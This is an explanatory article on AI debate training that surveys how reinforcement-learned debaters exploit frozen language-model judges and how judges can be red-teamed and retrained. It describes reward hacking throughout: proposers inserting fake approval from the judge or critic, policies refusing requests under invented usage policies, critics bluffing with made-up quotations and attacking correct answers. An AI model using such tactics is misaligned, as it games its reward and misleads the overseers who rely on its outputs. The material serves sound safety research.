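# Updating the judge in AI debate training: red-teaming, retraining on exploits, and whether the process converges

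## What is debate training, and why does the judge become a target?

Debate training is a way to train AI models on questions whose answers people cannot easily check. One model, the proposer, answers a question. A second, the critic, argues that the answer is wrong. A third, the judge, reads the exchange and gives a verdict, which determines the reward for the other two. The two debaters are trained by reinforcement learning. They produce many attempts, and an algorithm adjusts their weights to make highly rewarded attempts more frequent.

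The reward doesn't depend on ground truth, the correct verdict established independently of the judge, because debate training is meant for cases where nobody has it. The debaters therefore learn to win the judge's verdict, which trains them to be right only to the extent that the judge is right. The judge is usually a language model too, with blind spots, and a debater that happens to exploit one is rewarded for it. It is an open question whether a developer can fix those blind spots faster than the debaters find new ones.

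### The debate game

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) sets out the original game. Two agents see a question, each states an answer, and they take turns making short statements up to a limit. A judge, who is human in this proposal, reads the exchange and picks a winner, and each agent tries to maximise its chance of winning. In the paper's example, the question is where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The traveller, who is the judge, hadn't thought of any of this and only has to judge the point where the argument stops.

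The proposal rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". A liar has to defend every part of a false story, while the opponent can choose the weakest part and narrow the argument to a detail the judge can check. If the claim holds, honest answers win, so training models to win also trains them to be honest. Irving and colleagues support the idea with a theorem from complexity theory. It shows that if both debaters play perfectly, a judge limited to fast (polynomial-time) computation can settle any question in PSPACE, a class of problems thought to go far beyond what such a judge could solve alone.

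The theorem assumes a good judge, though. The judge in the proof is chosen to fit the problem, so the final check is always correct. Whether the central claim holds for real judges is an empirical question, as the three authors say, and they list ways it could fail. A judge who already believes a falsehood may keep believing it whatever the critic says, and one who cannot follow the terms of an argument may accept a step that only looks logical. In either case, lying could be easier than refuting the lie.

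Recent experiments mostly use an asymmetric form of debate, in which a proposer writes a solution and a critic attacks it. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained one Gemini model to play both roles on competition-style mathematics problems. (RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a model supplies the reward.) A weaker Gemini model judges whether the proposer's final answer is correct. This judge is frozen, meaning its weights do not change while the debaters train. Its verdict is sampled eight times for each debate. The proposer's reward, r, is the fraction of verdicts in its favour, and the critic's is 1 − r, so any gain for one is a loss for the other. If six of the eight verdicts favour the proposer, for example, the proposer receives 0.75 and the critic 0.25.

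This version gives up a property that Irving and colleagues valued in their game, where no one has to lie because both agents may argue for the same answer. Here the critic earns nothing from a correct solution unless the judge wrongly rejects it. Brown-Cohen and Kenton openly accept this in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a blog post that shares its title with the paper. They compare the critic to a highly motivated defence attorney, and point out that a developer would deploy only the proposer's first answer and discard the rest of the debate. On that view, a dishonest critic does no harm as long as its attacks leave the proposer's training signal accurate.

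### How reinforcement learning finds the judge's mistakes

The mechanism is simple enough to follow by hand. Take group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common algorithm for training language models to reason. The policy, which is the model in training, produces a group of G answers to the same question. The judge gives each answer i a reward r_i. The algorithm then works out how far each reward stands above or below the group's average:

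$$A_i = \frac{r_i - m}{s}$$

m is the mean of the group's G rewards and s is their standard deviation. Implementations add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. Training makes answers with a positive A_i more probable and answers with a negative A_i less probable. Suppose the judge accepts one of eight answers to a hard question. The mean is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.33, so A_i is about +2.65 for the accepted answer and −0.38 for each of the other seven. If the judge had accepted six of the eight, A_i would have been only about +0.58 for each accepted answer.

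Nothing in the formula refers to truth, so if the one accepted answer was wrong, the update still pushes the policy hard towards it. At the next step the policy produces that kind of answer a little more often, the judge accepts it again, and the push repeats. Gupta and Joshi (2026) write in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies on faulty reward signals, that "GRPO amplifies whatever the verifier accepts". Other algorithms, such as the proprietary one Kenton and colleagues used, calculate the update differently, but they all reinforce what earned reward.

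A mistake spreads in this way only if the policy produces the faulty answer at least occasionally and the judge accepts it. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, call the product of these two rates exposure. A blind spot in the judge does no damage during training if no debater ever finds it. The arithmetic above also suggests that hard questions are the dangerous ones, since fooling the judge may be the only way to earn reward on them. In Lyu and colleagues' experiments, policies learned to exploit judges only on hard problems, and did so in 12 of 21 runs where the researchers had planted the faulty patterns in the starting model. Those runs trained a single policy with no critic, and the judge had the reference answer, so they show that the mechanism exists but not how strong it is in debate.

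The result is a form of reward hacking. *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* (2026) gives a standard definition that goes back to Skalse and colleagues (2022): a policy trained on a proxy reward learns to exploit loopholes in the proxy instead of solving the task that the true reward would measure. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) separates exploits of surface features such as length, exploits of the evaluator, and exploits of the surrounding environment, such as rewriting the tests that grade a program. Judge hacking in debate belongs mainly to the second group, although exploiting a judge's preference for long answers would also fit the first.

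Brown-Cohen and Kenton suspect that this is unavoidable with a single policy. They hypothesise that strong optimisation against any fixed source of reward, however intelligent, will find and exploit its flaws unless something in the process counteracts it. They propose the critic for this role. Their hope is reasonable, but the critic trains against the same judge, and the same formula reinforces whatever works for the critic.

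### Which mistakes pay whom

A judge can err by accepting a wrong answer (a false accept) or rejecting a right one (a false reject). Because the debaters' rewards sum to one, a false accept raises the proposer's reward and lowers the critic's by the same amount, and a false reject does the reverse.

When a persuader argues without a critic, the only judge errors it gains from causing are false accepts. Language-model judges can be prone to these errors even before a persuader is trained against them. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) tested an off-the-shelf GPT-4-Turbo judge with a lone persuader that had not been trained to persuade and argued for the correct side exactly half the time. The judge agreed with the persuader in 72% of cases, so at least 22 of every 100 verdicts were false accepts. They fine-tuned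 the judge on human verdicts before training any model against it.

Adding a critic helps counter false accepts but creates a party that benefits from false rejects. The critic also moves second, so it can fit its attack to the solution, while the proposer has to write a solution that will withstand an attack it hasn't seen. Brown-Cohen and Kenton see this as a clear advantage for the critic, at least with their current judge, and had to limit the length of its critiques to keep the game balanced.

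A phrase that always sways the judge also does more harm when the proposer finds it than when the critic does. If a critic found a phrase that made the judge reject every solution, all the proposer's attempts would earn zero, so each A_i would be zero and the proposer would learn nothing from the verdicts. But once a proposer has a phrase that always wins, wrong answers earn as much as right ones and usually take less work.

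### Accuracy and exploitability

An accurate judge is fairly safe to train against if its errors are random. Suppose a judge accepts 80% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones, with no pattern to its mistakes. The proposer then earns an average reward of 0.8 for a right answer and 0.1 for a wrong one. The gap of 0.7 still favours right answers, and the noise mostly slows learning. Gupta and Joshi find this pattern across much of the literature they reviewed, with exceptions where training has a fixed budget or where particular models are especially sensitive to noise.

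Errors that follow a pattern are different because a policy can learn to exploit them. A judge might give the right verdict on 95% of ordinary answers but always accept one odd form of wrong answer, such as a bare number followed by a remark that a colleague has already verified it. This form might appear once in a test set of 1,000 ordinary answers, so fixing the flaw would raise measured accuracy only from 95.0% to 95.1%, and few developers would notice. But a policy that produced only wrong answers of this form would earn the full reward every time, and the judge's accuracy on its output would be zero.

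A judge's accuracy is an average over whichever answers someone collected. Exploitability measures how much a debater trained against that particular judge can gain from its errors within a stated training budget. The definition includes the budget because a judge that resists exploitation for a hundred training steps may not resist it for ten thousand. If a debater falsely claims that a colleague verified its answer, the critic can object, but the objection won't help if the judge accepts answers in that form regardless.

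Lyu and colleagues trained the same starting policies against two related judges, one with a measured accuracy of 0.979 and the other 0.933. On hard problems, policies exploited the more accurate judge in all three runs and the less accurate judge in one run. Across their four main judges, predicting that the less accurate judge would be exploited more scored 0.379, where chance is 0.5. Accuracy therefore looks like a poor guide to which judges will be exploited. But four judges are a small sample, and the policies had again been primed with the faulty patterns, so these results are too weak to show that accuracy is harmful.

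Even a direct count of false accepts can mislead. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) describes tests with a checker that wrongly accepted any number within a certain interval around the true answer. When the experimenters halved the interval and placed it entirely on one side of the true answer, the checker made fewer false accepts at the start of training, but the trained models were worse. This is probably because one-sided errors steadily push a model towards overestimating or underestimating. This checker also did not read a debate.

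In a small early debate experiment, Irving and colleagues trained a judge to recognise handwritten digits from six visible pixels, froze it, and let an honest player and a liar take turns choosing the pixels. The judge named 59.4% of the digits correctly from random pixels, and the honest player won 88.9% of the debates. The two figures are not quite comparable, because the judge in a debate only has to choose between two claimed digits. The judge's mistakes on random pixels were spread fairly widely over the digits, but the successful lies clustered on 8 and 9, because the players could reveal only inked pixels and so could not point to the white gap that rules out an 8. Debate improved the verdicts overall, but the search for winning moves concentrated the remaining errors where the judge was weakest.

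### Measuring a judge during training

To see hacking as it happens, researchers compare the judge's verdicts with ground truth on tasks where they have it, such as mathematics with known answers, and keep that truth out of the reward. Every verdict falls into one cell of a two-by-two table, the confusion matrix. Here it holds 100 invented verdicts on a strong proposer with 90 right answers:

| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects |
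|---|---|---|
| Answer is right | True positive (TP): 87 | False negative (FN), a false reject: 3 |
| Answer is wrong | False positive (FP), a false accept: 7 | True negative (TN): 3 |

The judge is right in 90 cases out of 100. That sounds respectable until one looks at the bottom row, where it passes seven of the ten wrong answers. A judge that accepted everything would also score 90%. Kenton and colleagues therefore use the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which draws on all four cells:

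$$\text{MCC} = \frac{TP \times TN - FP \times FN}{\sqrt{N_{\text{acc}} \times N_{\text{right}} \times N_{\text{wrong}} \times N_{\text{rej}}}}$$

The terms under the root are the totals of the table's columns and rows. The judge accepts N_acc answers and rejects N_rej, while N_right answers are right and N_wrong are wrong. The coefficient runs from 1 for perfect verdicts, through 0 for verdicts unrelated to the truth, to −1 for verdicts that are always wrong. In the example, the numerator is 87 × 3 − 7 × 3 = 240 and the denominator is √(94 × 90 × 10 × 6), about 712, which gives an MCC of 0.34. False accepts and false rejects both lower the MCC, so hacking by either debater reduces it. Kenton and colleagues define reward hacking in their experiments as a fall in the judge's MCC during training.

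The definition is practical, but the MCC can fall even when the judge's error rates have not changed. Suppose a judge correctly assesses 90% of right answers and 90% of wrong answers. When half the proposer's answers are right, the judge's MCC is 0.80. When the proposer improves to 90% right, the MCC drops to 0.62. The MCC is also undefined if a policy produces only wrong answers, because the denominator is then zero. It is safer to read the MCC alongside the reward and the proposer's true accuracy, which Kenton and colleagues also plot. If reward rises while accuracy falls, that is hard to explain unless the proposer is exploiting the judge.

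### Three points at which to intervene

A developer who wants to improve the judge can act at three points. Before training, they can attack the judge deliberately to find its weaknesses. After a training run or a search for weaknesses, they can collect the attacks that worked, label them with the correct verdicts, and retrain the judge on them. Or they can update the judge repeatedly while the debaters are still learning, so that it is not a fixed target.

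Researchers disagree about how far such updating can go. Kenton and colleagues think that as models grow more capable, debate with a frozen judge is more likely to keep working than continual updating of the reward model, because the critic's ability grows along with the proposer's. Irving and colleagues fixed their judge in the digit experiment for a more basic reason. They wrote that training the judge and debaters together would have been a bad test of debate, since it assumes that someone knows the truth during the game, and debate is supposed to work without that knowledge.

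## What exploits have debaters found in judges that were not updated?

Two debate training experiments published in 2026 also kept the judge frozen, and both teams examined transcripts to see how the debaters were winning. Two related studies, one without reinforcement learning and one without a critic, found similar behaviour. The four studies together provide a first list of the weaknesses that a judge update would have to remove.

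### Proposers that supply their own verdict

Kenton and colleagues trained debaters from a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model and used the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. Flash Lite solves about 67% of the problems on its own. The debaters' model started slightly below that level and soon passed it, so for most of the training the judge assessed solutions from a model better at the task than itself. For comparison, the team also trained a proposer without a critic, with the judge reading only the solution.

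This lone proposer earned more and more reward while its accuracy peaked and then fell. It learned to insert comments in its solution as if from the judge or a nonexistent critic. It did this in about 90% of its outputs when training was 30% complete, and in almost all of them by 60%. The proposer also adopted an authoritative tone, relied on unproven shortcuts and sometimes declared the problem itself flawed. Meanwhile, the judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and mostly repeated the proposer's steps.

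One transcript shows how crude an exploit can be. In the problem, a boss puts nine numbered letters on a secretary's pile, one at a time and in order, and the secretary types whichever letter is on top when there is time. Letter 8 was typed before lunch, and the debaters must work out how many typing orders are possible after lunch. The proposer reasoned that any subset of letters 1 to 7 might remain, which gives 2⁷ = 128 subsets, and that letter 9 would then arrive and be typed first. But the secretary may have typed letter 9 already, or it may arrive later in the afternoon. If k old letters remain, letter 9 has k + 1 possible places in the order, or it is absent, which makes k + 2 possibilities. Adding these up over all the subsets gives the correct answer, 704. The proposer filled the rest of its output with imagined approval, such as "Bob can't find flaws" (Bob is the critic's name in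 these prompts). The judge accepted 128, although its summary had letter 9 typed last and the proposer had put it first.

The judge's prompt already told it to be objective and to ignore persuasive language, so a written warning was not enough.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, found a related exploit on general user requests, again with no critic. They trained small judges to imitate the scores of a larger model, gpt-oss-120b, and then trained policies against the small judges. Policies trained against judges that scored without reasoning first showed the familiar pattern, in which their reward rose while their score from gpt-oss-120b eventually fell. Policies trained against judges that reasoned first scored well with gpt-oss-120b too. When the team read the outputs, they found that these policies had learned to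 refuse the request, invent a usage policy that the request supposedly violated, and add an assessment saying that the refusal was appropriate.

This exploit also worked on a judge from another developer. Arena-Hard-V2 is a public benchmark on which GPT-4.1 compares a model's answers with those of a baseline model. A policy built on Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, won about 90% of its creative-writing comparisons against Gemini 2.0 Flash. The small judges had learned from gpt-oss-120b's reasoning and unsurprisingly shared its blind spots, but GPT-4.1 had played no part in the training. The exploit also got past a rule in gpt-oss-120b's prompt, which Liu and colleagues had added after seeing adversarial outputs in a preliminary experiment. So a developer who replaces an exploited judge with a stronger one, or uses a stronger one to label the attacks, can't assume that the new judge is immune.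 A critic might have pointed out that the usage policy didn't exist, but nobody tested whether that would have changed the judges' decisions.

### What a critic prevents

When Kenton and colleagues added a critic and limited the length of its critiques, the judge's MCC stayed stable for much longer. Late in training, the proposer no longer impersonated anyone, but it still took shortcuts and occasionally called a problem flawed. Its accuracy on held-out problems peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% for the lone proposer and 77.3% for a proposer rewarded according to the correct answers. Debate therefore closed about 45% of the gap between those two baselines.

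The two-point gain is small, and the team puts more weight on what happened after the peak. With further training, the lone proposer's accuracy declined, while the debate-trained proposer's stayed roughly level. This stability matters more than a slightly higher peak because a developer without ground truth can't tell when accuracy has peaked and stop training there.

The comparison warrants some caution. The baseline figure pools three runs and the debate figure four, with different word limits and prompts, while the ground-truth figure comes from a single run. The team calculated a 99.87% probability that debate had the higher peak, but notes that this is overconfident because it treats several attempts at the same question as independent. Debate training would also delay hacking just by learning more slowly, since it used a learning rate four times lower and only about half of each batch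 trained the proposer's solutions.

A check on the training dynamics makes that explanation less likely to be complete. The team matched proposers with critics from slightly earlier and slightly later in training. Up to about 40% of the way through, later proposers won more often against the same critic. After that, neither side improved consistently, and there was no clear sign of the two cycling through strategies. The debaters had apparently stopped making much progress and were no longer moving toward the exploits the lone proposer had found. But each match spanned only 5% of training in either direction, so the check could have missed a slow cycle.

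It is less clear whether the critic needs training. In preliminary experiments by Kenton and colleagues, debate with a frozen critic did no better than having no critic at all, and they concluded that the critic has to learn alongside the proposer. Arcadia Alignment, a group that does empirical research on debate, reached a different result in 2026 with a cheaper method that changes no weights. For each question, it sampled 50 solutions and 50 critiques of each solution, and a judge scored every pair. Choosing the highest-scoring solutions then imitates what training would reinforce. In the idealised limit, the chosen solution is

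$$a^* = \arg\max_a \min_c J(a, c)$$

J(a, c) is the judge's probability that solution a is correct after reading critique c. The critic picks the critique that lowers this probability most, and the proposer picks the solution whose probability stays highest after that critique. In practice, the group simulated picking the best of about ten samples, and it could set the strength of selection separately for the critic and the proposer.

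The main tests used Claude Sonnet 4.6 for both debaters and a weaker Qwen model as the judge, on 28 questions from programming, Lean proofs and visual puzzles. When there was no critic, picking the solutions that the judge rated highest lowered accuracy on the programming questions. Adding an unselected critique was enough to reverse this. Picking the most damaging critique instead barely changed the proposer's accuracy any further on any of the three kinds of task.

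The two findings may be compatible. Selection works on one question at a time, so unlike reinforcement learning, it can't teach a proposer a trick that works on every question. Arcadia Alignment names this as a limitation. When Kenton and colleagues trained on only a fifth of their problems, the proposer's learned ability to please the judge carried over to new problems better than its mathematical skill did. They suggest that a judge's weaknesses vary less from question to question than mathematical skills do. A critic that never adapts might therefore cope with a few carefully chosen wrong solutions and still fail against a proposer that has learned one phrase that reliably persuades the judge. This is a guess, because neither team has tested it directly.

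### What critics learn instead

The critic also exploited the judge. In preliminary runs without a word limit, its critiques grew much longer, it won on almost all problems, and the proposer's accuracy collapsed. Kenton and colleagues attribute this to the judge's bias towards long text. They then set limits of 50, 100 or 150 words on the critique and deducted reward in proportion to any excess. They think judge hacking is the default outcome of debate training with current models unless there is some such restriction.

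The critic did some useful work, often pointing to steps that the proposer had skipped or claims it hadn't justified. It also quibbled about the wording of problems, such as whether a number had to be real, which sometimes won it a few of the judge's eight votes but rarely a majority. Kenton and colleagues describe critiques in bold and capitals that insisted the judge must rule against a "catastrophic, irrefutable flaw", but the standard judge usually still worked through the mathematics. In one transcript, the critic accused a correct solution of contradicting itself over a special case, and the judge checked the algebra and sided with the proposer.

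The wording of the critic's instructions made no lasting difference. One prompt told the critic that its duty was to the truth and that it should confirm correct solutions. Another told it to present the strongest evidence against the solution. Critics often conceded early in training, but by the end they rarely did under either prompt.

To test a weaker judge, the team turned off the judge's hidden reasoning and limited its written response to fewer than 50 words. The critic then mainly bluffed, making up quotations from the proposer or falsely claiming that the proposer had misread the question, and this easily swayed the judge.

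Judge hacking got worse in a concurrent experiment that Kenton and colleagues contrast with their own. The debaters were based on Qwen3-30B-A3B, the main judge was the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B, and the questions came from the harder levels of MATH, a standard set of competition problems. One version of the debate ended after the critic's first critique. A longer version added a rebuttal from the proposer and a final reply from the critic. In the longer version, the share of correct verdicts fell sharply after about 50 training steps, mostly because the judge rejected more and more right answers.

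The critic learned to condemn every solution as incomplete or inadequate in harsh, emotive language, whether or not it contained an error. In the longer version, it also learned to agree with the solution at first, then attack it in the last turn, when the proposer could no longer reply. A judge built on the same model as the debaters showed the same trend, but more slowly and less severely.

Even so, the proposer's accuracy kept rising, and with the weak judge it ended above that of a proposer trained alone. Suppose the critic has driven the judge to accept only 20% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones. A right answer is still four times as likely to be rewarded, so training still reinforces right answers. That signal disappears once the judge accepts right answers no more often than wrong ones, as when it rejects everything. The judge may have come close to rejecting everything in the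 runs without word limits, where the critic won on almost all problems and accuracy collapsed.

The experimenters are cautious about these results because they showed only one random seed on one dataset, had refined the debate prompts more than the lone proposer's prompts, and had run too few controls to show which parts of the set-up mattered. Kenton and colleagues add that the debaters' model could already solve most of the problems, and think this is why the experimenters limited its reasoning to 768 tokens (word fragments). Some of the gain in accuracy may therefore have come from learning to work within that limit. The judges, problems and length rules all differed between the two experiments, so nobody can yet say which difference kept the judge stable in only one of them.

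### Giving the proposer a reply

One remedy for unfair critiques is to let the proposer rebut them, which Kenton and colleagues found helped their weakened judge. The judge's MCC declined least with a critique and a rebuttal, more with only a critique, and most with neither. With the rebuttal, the proposer was nearly as accurate as it had been under the standard judge with only a critique. In preliminary tests, a rebuttal did not help the standard judge, probably because there was little decline left to prevent.

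In its rebuttals, the proposer went beyond reasoned argument, using bold text and capitals and accusing the critic of misconduct. In Arcadia Alignment's selection experiments, a rebuttal raised the proposer's accuracy on programming questions and visual puzzles, but on Lean proofs the proposer won more debates while being right less often. Speaking last can evidently give the proposer an advantage that it uses to defend wrong answers.

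### Flaws of the judge and flaws of the rules

Some of these exploits work because the judge responds to things that are irrelevant to the answer. Others result from how the game rewards debaters and the order in which they speak. This difference affects what updating the judge can achieve.

| Exploit | Who uses it | Main source | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating the judge or critic; approving one's own output | Proposer | Judge | Retrain on labelled examples |
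| Very long critiques | Critic | Judge | Retrain, or limit length |
| Bold text, capitals, demands for a verdict | Both | Judge | Retrain, or strip the formatting |
| Invented quotations | Critic | Judge | Search the transcript for the quoted words |
| Attacking right answers | Critic | Rules | Change the critic's reward |
| Agreeing first, attacking in the last turn | Critic | Rules | Change the order of turns |

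None of the four studies retrained its judge on the exploits it found, so the remedies are predictions.

Impersonation looks like the easiest exploit to fix by retraining the judge. It is recognisable, has nothing to do with mathematics, and appeared in nearly every late output of the lone proposer, so a developer could collect thousands of examples on problems with known answers. The experiment with fewer problems suggests that the same weakness shows up on many questions, so repairing it on some should help on the others.

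Tone is harder to train against because the critics used emphatic language both when they were bluffing and when they had found a real error. A judge that learned to distrust emphasis would start to ignore good critiques, and more wrong answers would get through. The training examples would have to include emphatic critiques that are right and restrained ones that are wrong. Some exploits are easier to fix without retraining. A few lines of code can remove bold text before the judge sees it or check whether a quotation appears in the transcript.

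Judges also make mistakes when they can't check a claim themselves. In an example from Arcadia Alignment, the proposer gave a wrong formula for the average number of steps a random walk needs to visit every point of a branching network. One critique failed to find a case where the formula breaks down, and the judge gave the solution a 59% chance of being right. Another critique considered a centre with two end points and said that the answer there is 4, while the formula gives 6. The judge's estimate fell to zero. The formula is wrong, but the true value is 5. The walk reaches the first end point in one step, and each attempt to reach the other takes two steps and succeeds half the time, which adds four steps on average. The judge had to answer with a single word, so it had no room to work this out, and it reached the right verdict because of a wrong number. A similar false claim could have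 led it to reject a correct formula. Labelled examples can teach a judge to be wary of such claims, but it would still have to be able to check them.

Retraining the judge helps less with the flaws in the rules. If the proposer is right 75% of the time, then in three out of four debates the critic can earn reward only by getting the judge to reject a correct answer. A better judge makes this work less often, but an algorithm like GRPO reinforces a rare success on a hard case especially strongly. The critic's incentive to look for such cases also grows as the proposer improves, because there are fewer wrong answers left to attack. The distinction between flaws in the rules and flaws in the judge isn't strict, since a judge that never erred would make the flaws in the rules harmless.

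The paper on the Qwen experiment suggests penalising the critic heavily when the proposer can show that a critique is spurious, and having both sides submit their final statements simultaneously. Neither change had been tested, and the paper says it is unclear whether such patches would make the game robust or simply lead to the next failure. The penalty also requires someone to decide which critiques are spurious, and if the same judge decides, the original problem returns. Rewarding honesty may not be enough either, since a critic that Kenton and colleagues trained to bring the judge to the correct verdict made only slow progress.

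Kenton and colleagues ran the weakened judge with both debaters instructed to mislead it. The critic kept inventing arithmetic errors throughout training and the judge's verdicts were worse, but the proposer stopped trying to deceive the judge and reached about the same peak accuracy as in ordinary debate. This fits the view that developers can tolerate bad critiques if they will use only the proposer's first answer. It is much less reassuring for developers who also want to rely on the judge's verdicts.

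### What word limits cost

Word limits are the only remedy here that has worked in a full training run. They seem to do little harm on these mathematics problems, since runs with limits of 50, 100 and 150 words had similar dynamics and peak accuracy. In one transcript, a critic limited to 100 words explained that the proposer's minimum depended on a value the variables could never take, and the judge then correctly ruled against the solution.

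But while an error in a competition problem often fits into one or two sentences, a flaw in a large program or a research argument may take pages to explain, and those are closer to the tasks for which developers want debate training. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that the length limit may keep the critic from making substantive points, so that the judge misses subtle errors. Letting the critic reason privately at length doesn't help if it can't convey what it found.

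The limit also addresses only one of the judge's weaknesses. With a 150-word limit, the critic became more aggressive and could occasionally dominate the game, although the proposer's accuracy stayed stable. The team had the correct answers, so it could see accuracy collapse without a limit and recover with one. A developer who didn't know the answers would have to choose the limit without that feedback. Retraining the judge to stop favouring long text might allow a looser limit, but none of these experiments tried it.

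## How can a judge's weaknesses be found before training starts?

Researchers found the exploits in the last section by training debaters and then reading what they had written. Testing a judge this way takes a lot of compute, and the debaters have already learned an exploit by the time anyone finds it. Developers can look for weaknesses before training with methods that range from checking the judge against a list of known biases to sampling thousands of responses from the model that is about to be trained. Nearly all of this work concerns judges that grade one answer or choose between two, with no critic involved, so applying it to debate takes some guesswork.

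### Tests for known biases

The cheapest method starts from biases that people have already described. Ye, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Justice or Prejudice?*, turned twelve of them into automatic tests, in a framework called CALM. The list includes preferences for long answers, for answers in a certain position, for cited authorities, for majority opinions and for the judge's own writing. A second language model rewrites an answer, or the judge's instructions, to trigger one bias without changing whether the answer is right. To test for deference to authority, for example, it invents a book and cites it in the weaker of two answers. The judge assesses the pair before and after the change, and the robustness rate is the share of the |D| pairs in which its choice stays the same:

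$$\text{RR} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{i=1}^{|D|} \mathbb{1}[y_i = \hat{y}_i]$$

Here y_i is the judge's choice on the original pair and ŷ_i its choice on the altered one.

Judges sometimes change their choices at random, so this rate should be compared with how often the judge repeats its choice when nothing has changed. GPT-4-Turbo kept its choice in 84.6% of cases when a fake citation was added and 85.6% when none was, so the citations had little effect. ChatGPT kept its choice in 66.2% of cases with a fake citation and 90.6% without one. Tone had a larger effect on some models. On factual questions, Claude 3.5 repeated its choice 99.9% of the time when nothing changed, but only 66.0% of the time after an emotional rewrite. These models date from 2024, so the results are weak evidence about current judges, but the procedure works on any judge.

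The robustness rate is flawed for this purpose because a judge that sticks to a wrong choice counts as robust. Before debate training, a developer would need to count false accepts and false rejects separately, using questions with known answers.

A bigger problem is that the list is fixed. It doesn't include imitating the judge or the critic, which Kenton and colleagues' lone proposer tended to do. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026), which describes an unrelated method with a similar name, also warns that some biases may remain undocumented. Its method adjusts the judge's confidence across many groups of answers at once, including groups that nobody specified in advance. This may reduce the damage from an unknown bias, but a developer still wouldn't know what a debater might write to exploit it.

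A test can also target the right feature in the wrong part of the debate. Ye and colleagues found that judges generally marked down answers with emotional wording, but the critics in the Qwen debate experiment used emotive language to attack someone else's answer. Tests for a debate judge would therefore have to alter critiques and rebuttals as well as solutions.

### Searching for unknown biases

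*BiasScope* (Lai, Ou and colleagues, 2026) automates the search for biases that no one has listed yet. The method starts with seven known biases, a set of answer pairs in which one answer is better, and a stronger "teacher" model. The teacher rewrites the worse answer in each pair to show one of the known biases while trying to keep it wrong. The judge then picks an answer and explains its choice. When it picks wrongly, it has to justify its reasoning at greater length, and the teacher reads the justification and names the bias behind it.

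Each candidate bias must then pass a test on JudgeBench, a separate benchmark with objectively correct answers. The teacher writes the bias into the benchmark's wrong answers, and the bias stays on the list only if the judge makes more errors than before. Accepted biases feed into the next round, for at most four rounds.

Lai and colleagues ran the search on seven fairly small open models and found between 14 and 48 biases in each. One was a tendency to overvalue new or unusual information. Rewriting wrong answers to exploit these biases raised the judges' error rate on JudgeBench by 6.9 percentage points on average, and by 11.1 points in mathematics, where the judges had made the fewest errors before the rewriting.

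The counts of biases are less reliable than the overall effect. A candidate passes if the error rate rises at all, so some of the 48 are probably noise. Length also seems to account for much of the increase in errors. On another benchmark, the rewritten answers raised a Llama judge's error rate from 24.9% to 46.4%, but when the team cut them back to about the original length, the error rate fell to 27.9%. Fixing only the judge's preference for length might therefore solve a good part of the problem, though cutting the text may also have removed some of the biased wording.

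New biases became rarer over the rounds, which Lai and colleagues take as a sign that the search was gradually running out of biases it could find. But how many it can find depends on the teacher and the data. In a Llama judge, the search found 19 biases with gpt-oss-120b as the teacher and nine with the smaller gpt-oss-20b. In a Mistral judge, one round found 12 biases using a quarter of a large dataset and 27 using all of it. So a search that has stopped finding biases may find more with a better teacher or more examples.

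It also relies on the judge's written explanations of its decisions. Ye and colleagues found that judges praised answers for their citations, but gave refined answers higher scores without mentioning the refinement. The teacher could find it hard to spot a bias that the judge doesn't mention.

Flaws found in a cheap open model can turn up in a much more expensive one, which is encouraging for developers with a small budget. Lai and colleagues took ten biases found in a model with 1.5 billion parameters and used them to build a harder benchmark, JudgeBench-Pro. GPT-4o chose wrongly on 74.7% of the benchmark's pairs, where guessing would give 50%, while another commercial model, Doubao-Seed-1.6, chose wrongly on 20.4%. The team kept only pairs that had already fooled a third model, which inflates these rates.

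Two variations suit reward models, which return a numerical score instead of a written verdict. *RewardExplainer* (2026) describes a search that proposed six ways to fool such a model using only 50 scored pairs of responses. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) applies an exhaustive search, which scores every possible one-token response to a prompt and examines the highest and lowest scores. This search doesn't depend on a teacher's suggestions, but the number of possible responses grows so fast with length that searching every possible critique is infeasible.

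### Fuzzing the checker and the code around it

Software testers have long used fuzzing, which feeds a program many odd or malformed inputs to see which ones break it. Ray (2026), in *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, applied it to programs that supply rewards by checking answers mechanically, whether by comparing numbers, checking structured commands or running tests on code. These programs are not language models, but the approach partly carries over to debate judges.

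Ray's procedure is to define tasks with known answers, generate several types of misleading responses, pass each one to both a buggy checker and a strict one, record the results, and compute error rates. The most useful responses are those the buggy checker accepts and the strict one rejects, because they point to a specific repair. One buggy mathematics checker accepted any response whose first number was correct, even if it then gave a different final answer. It passed about 83% of wrong responses. Requiring a marked final answer cut this to 23%, and comparing the numbers more exactly cut it to zero on the cases tested.

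Ray had planted these bugs deliberately. Among real tools, the widely used math-verify accepted 10 of 60 wrong responses. All ten contained the right number in the text but didn't mark a final answer, so this could be seen as a disagreement about format. A stricter tool accepted none of the 60 and still passed all 40 right responses, though it could read fewer formats. A third tool rejected all 80 bad commands, but only because it could not parse any of them. A low false-accept rate therefore means little unless the developer also checks that the judge can process the inputs.

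Simple search found an exploit within two attempts in 94 of 100 trials on mathematics, though this was fairly easy because the buggy checker accepted so many wrong responses. In a more informative follow-up, Ray altered the responses that had worked, and after one round every case in the new batch fooled the buggy checker. The flaws evidently covered groups of similar responses, so a patch that blocks one exact string would leave similar exploits working.

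A language-model judge has no strict version to compare it with, but on questions with known answers, its verdicts can be compared with the correct ones. Ray's templates also don't reflect what a trained model would write, and the study trained no language model, so it can show that a flaw exists but not that a debater would find it.

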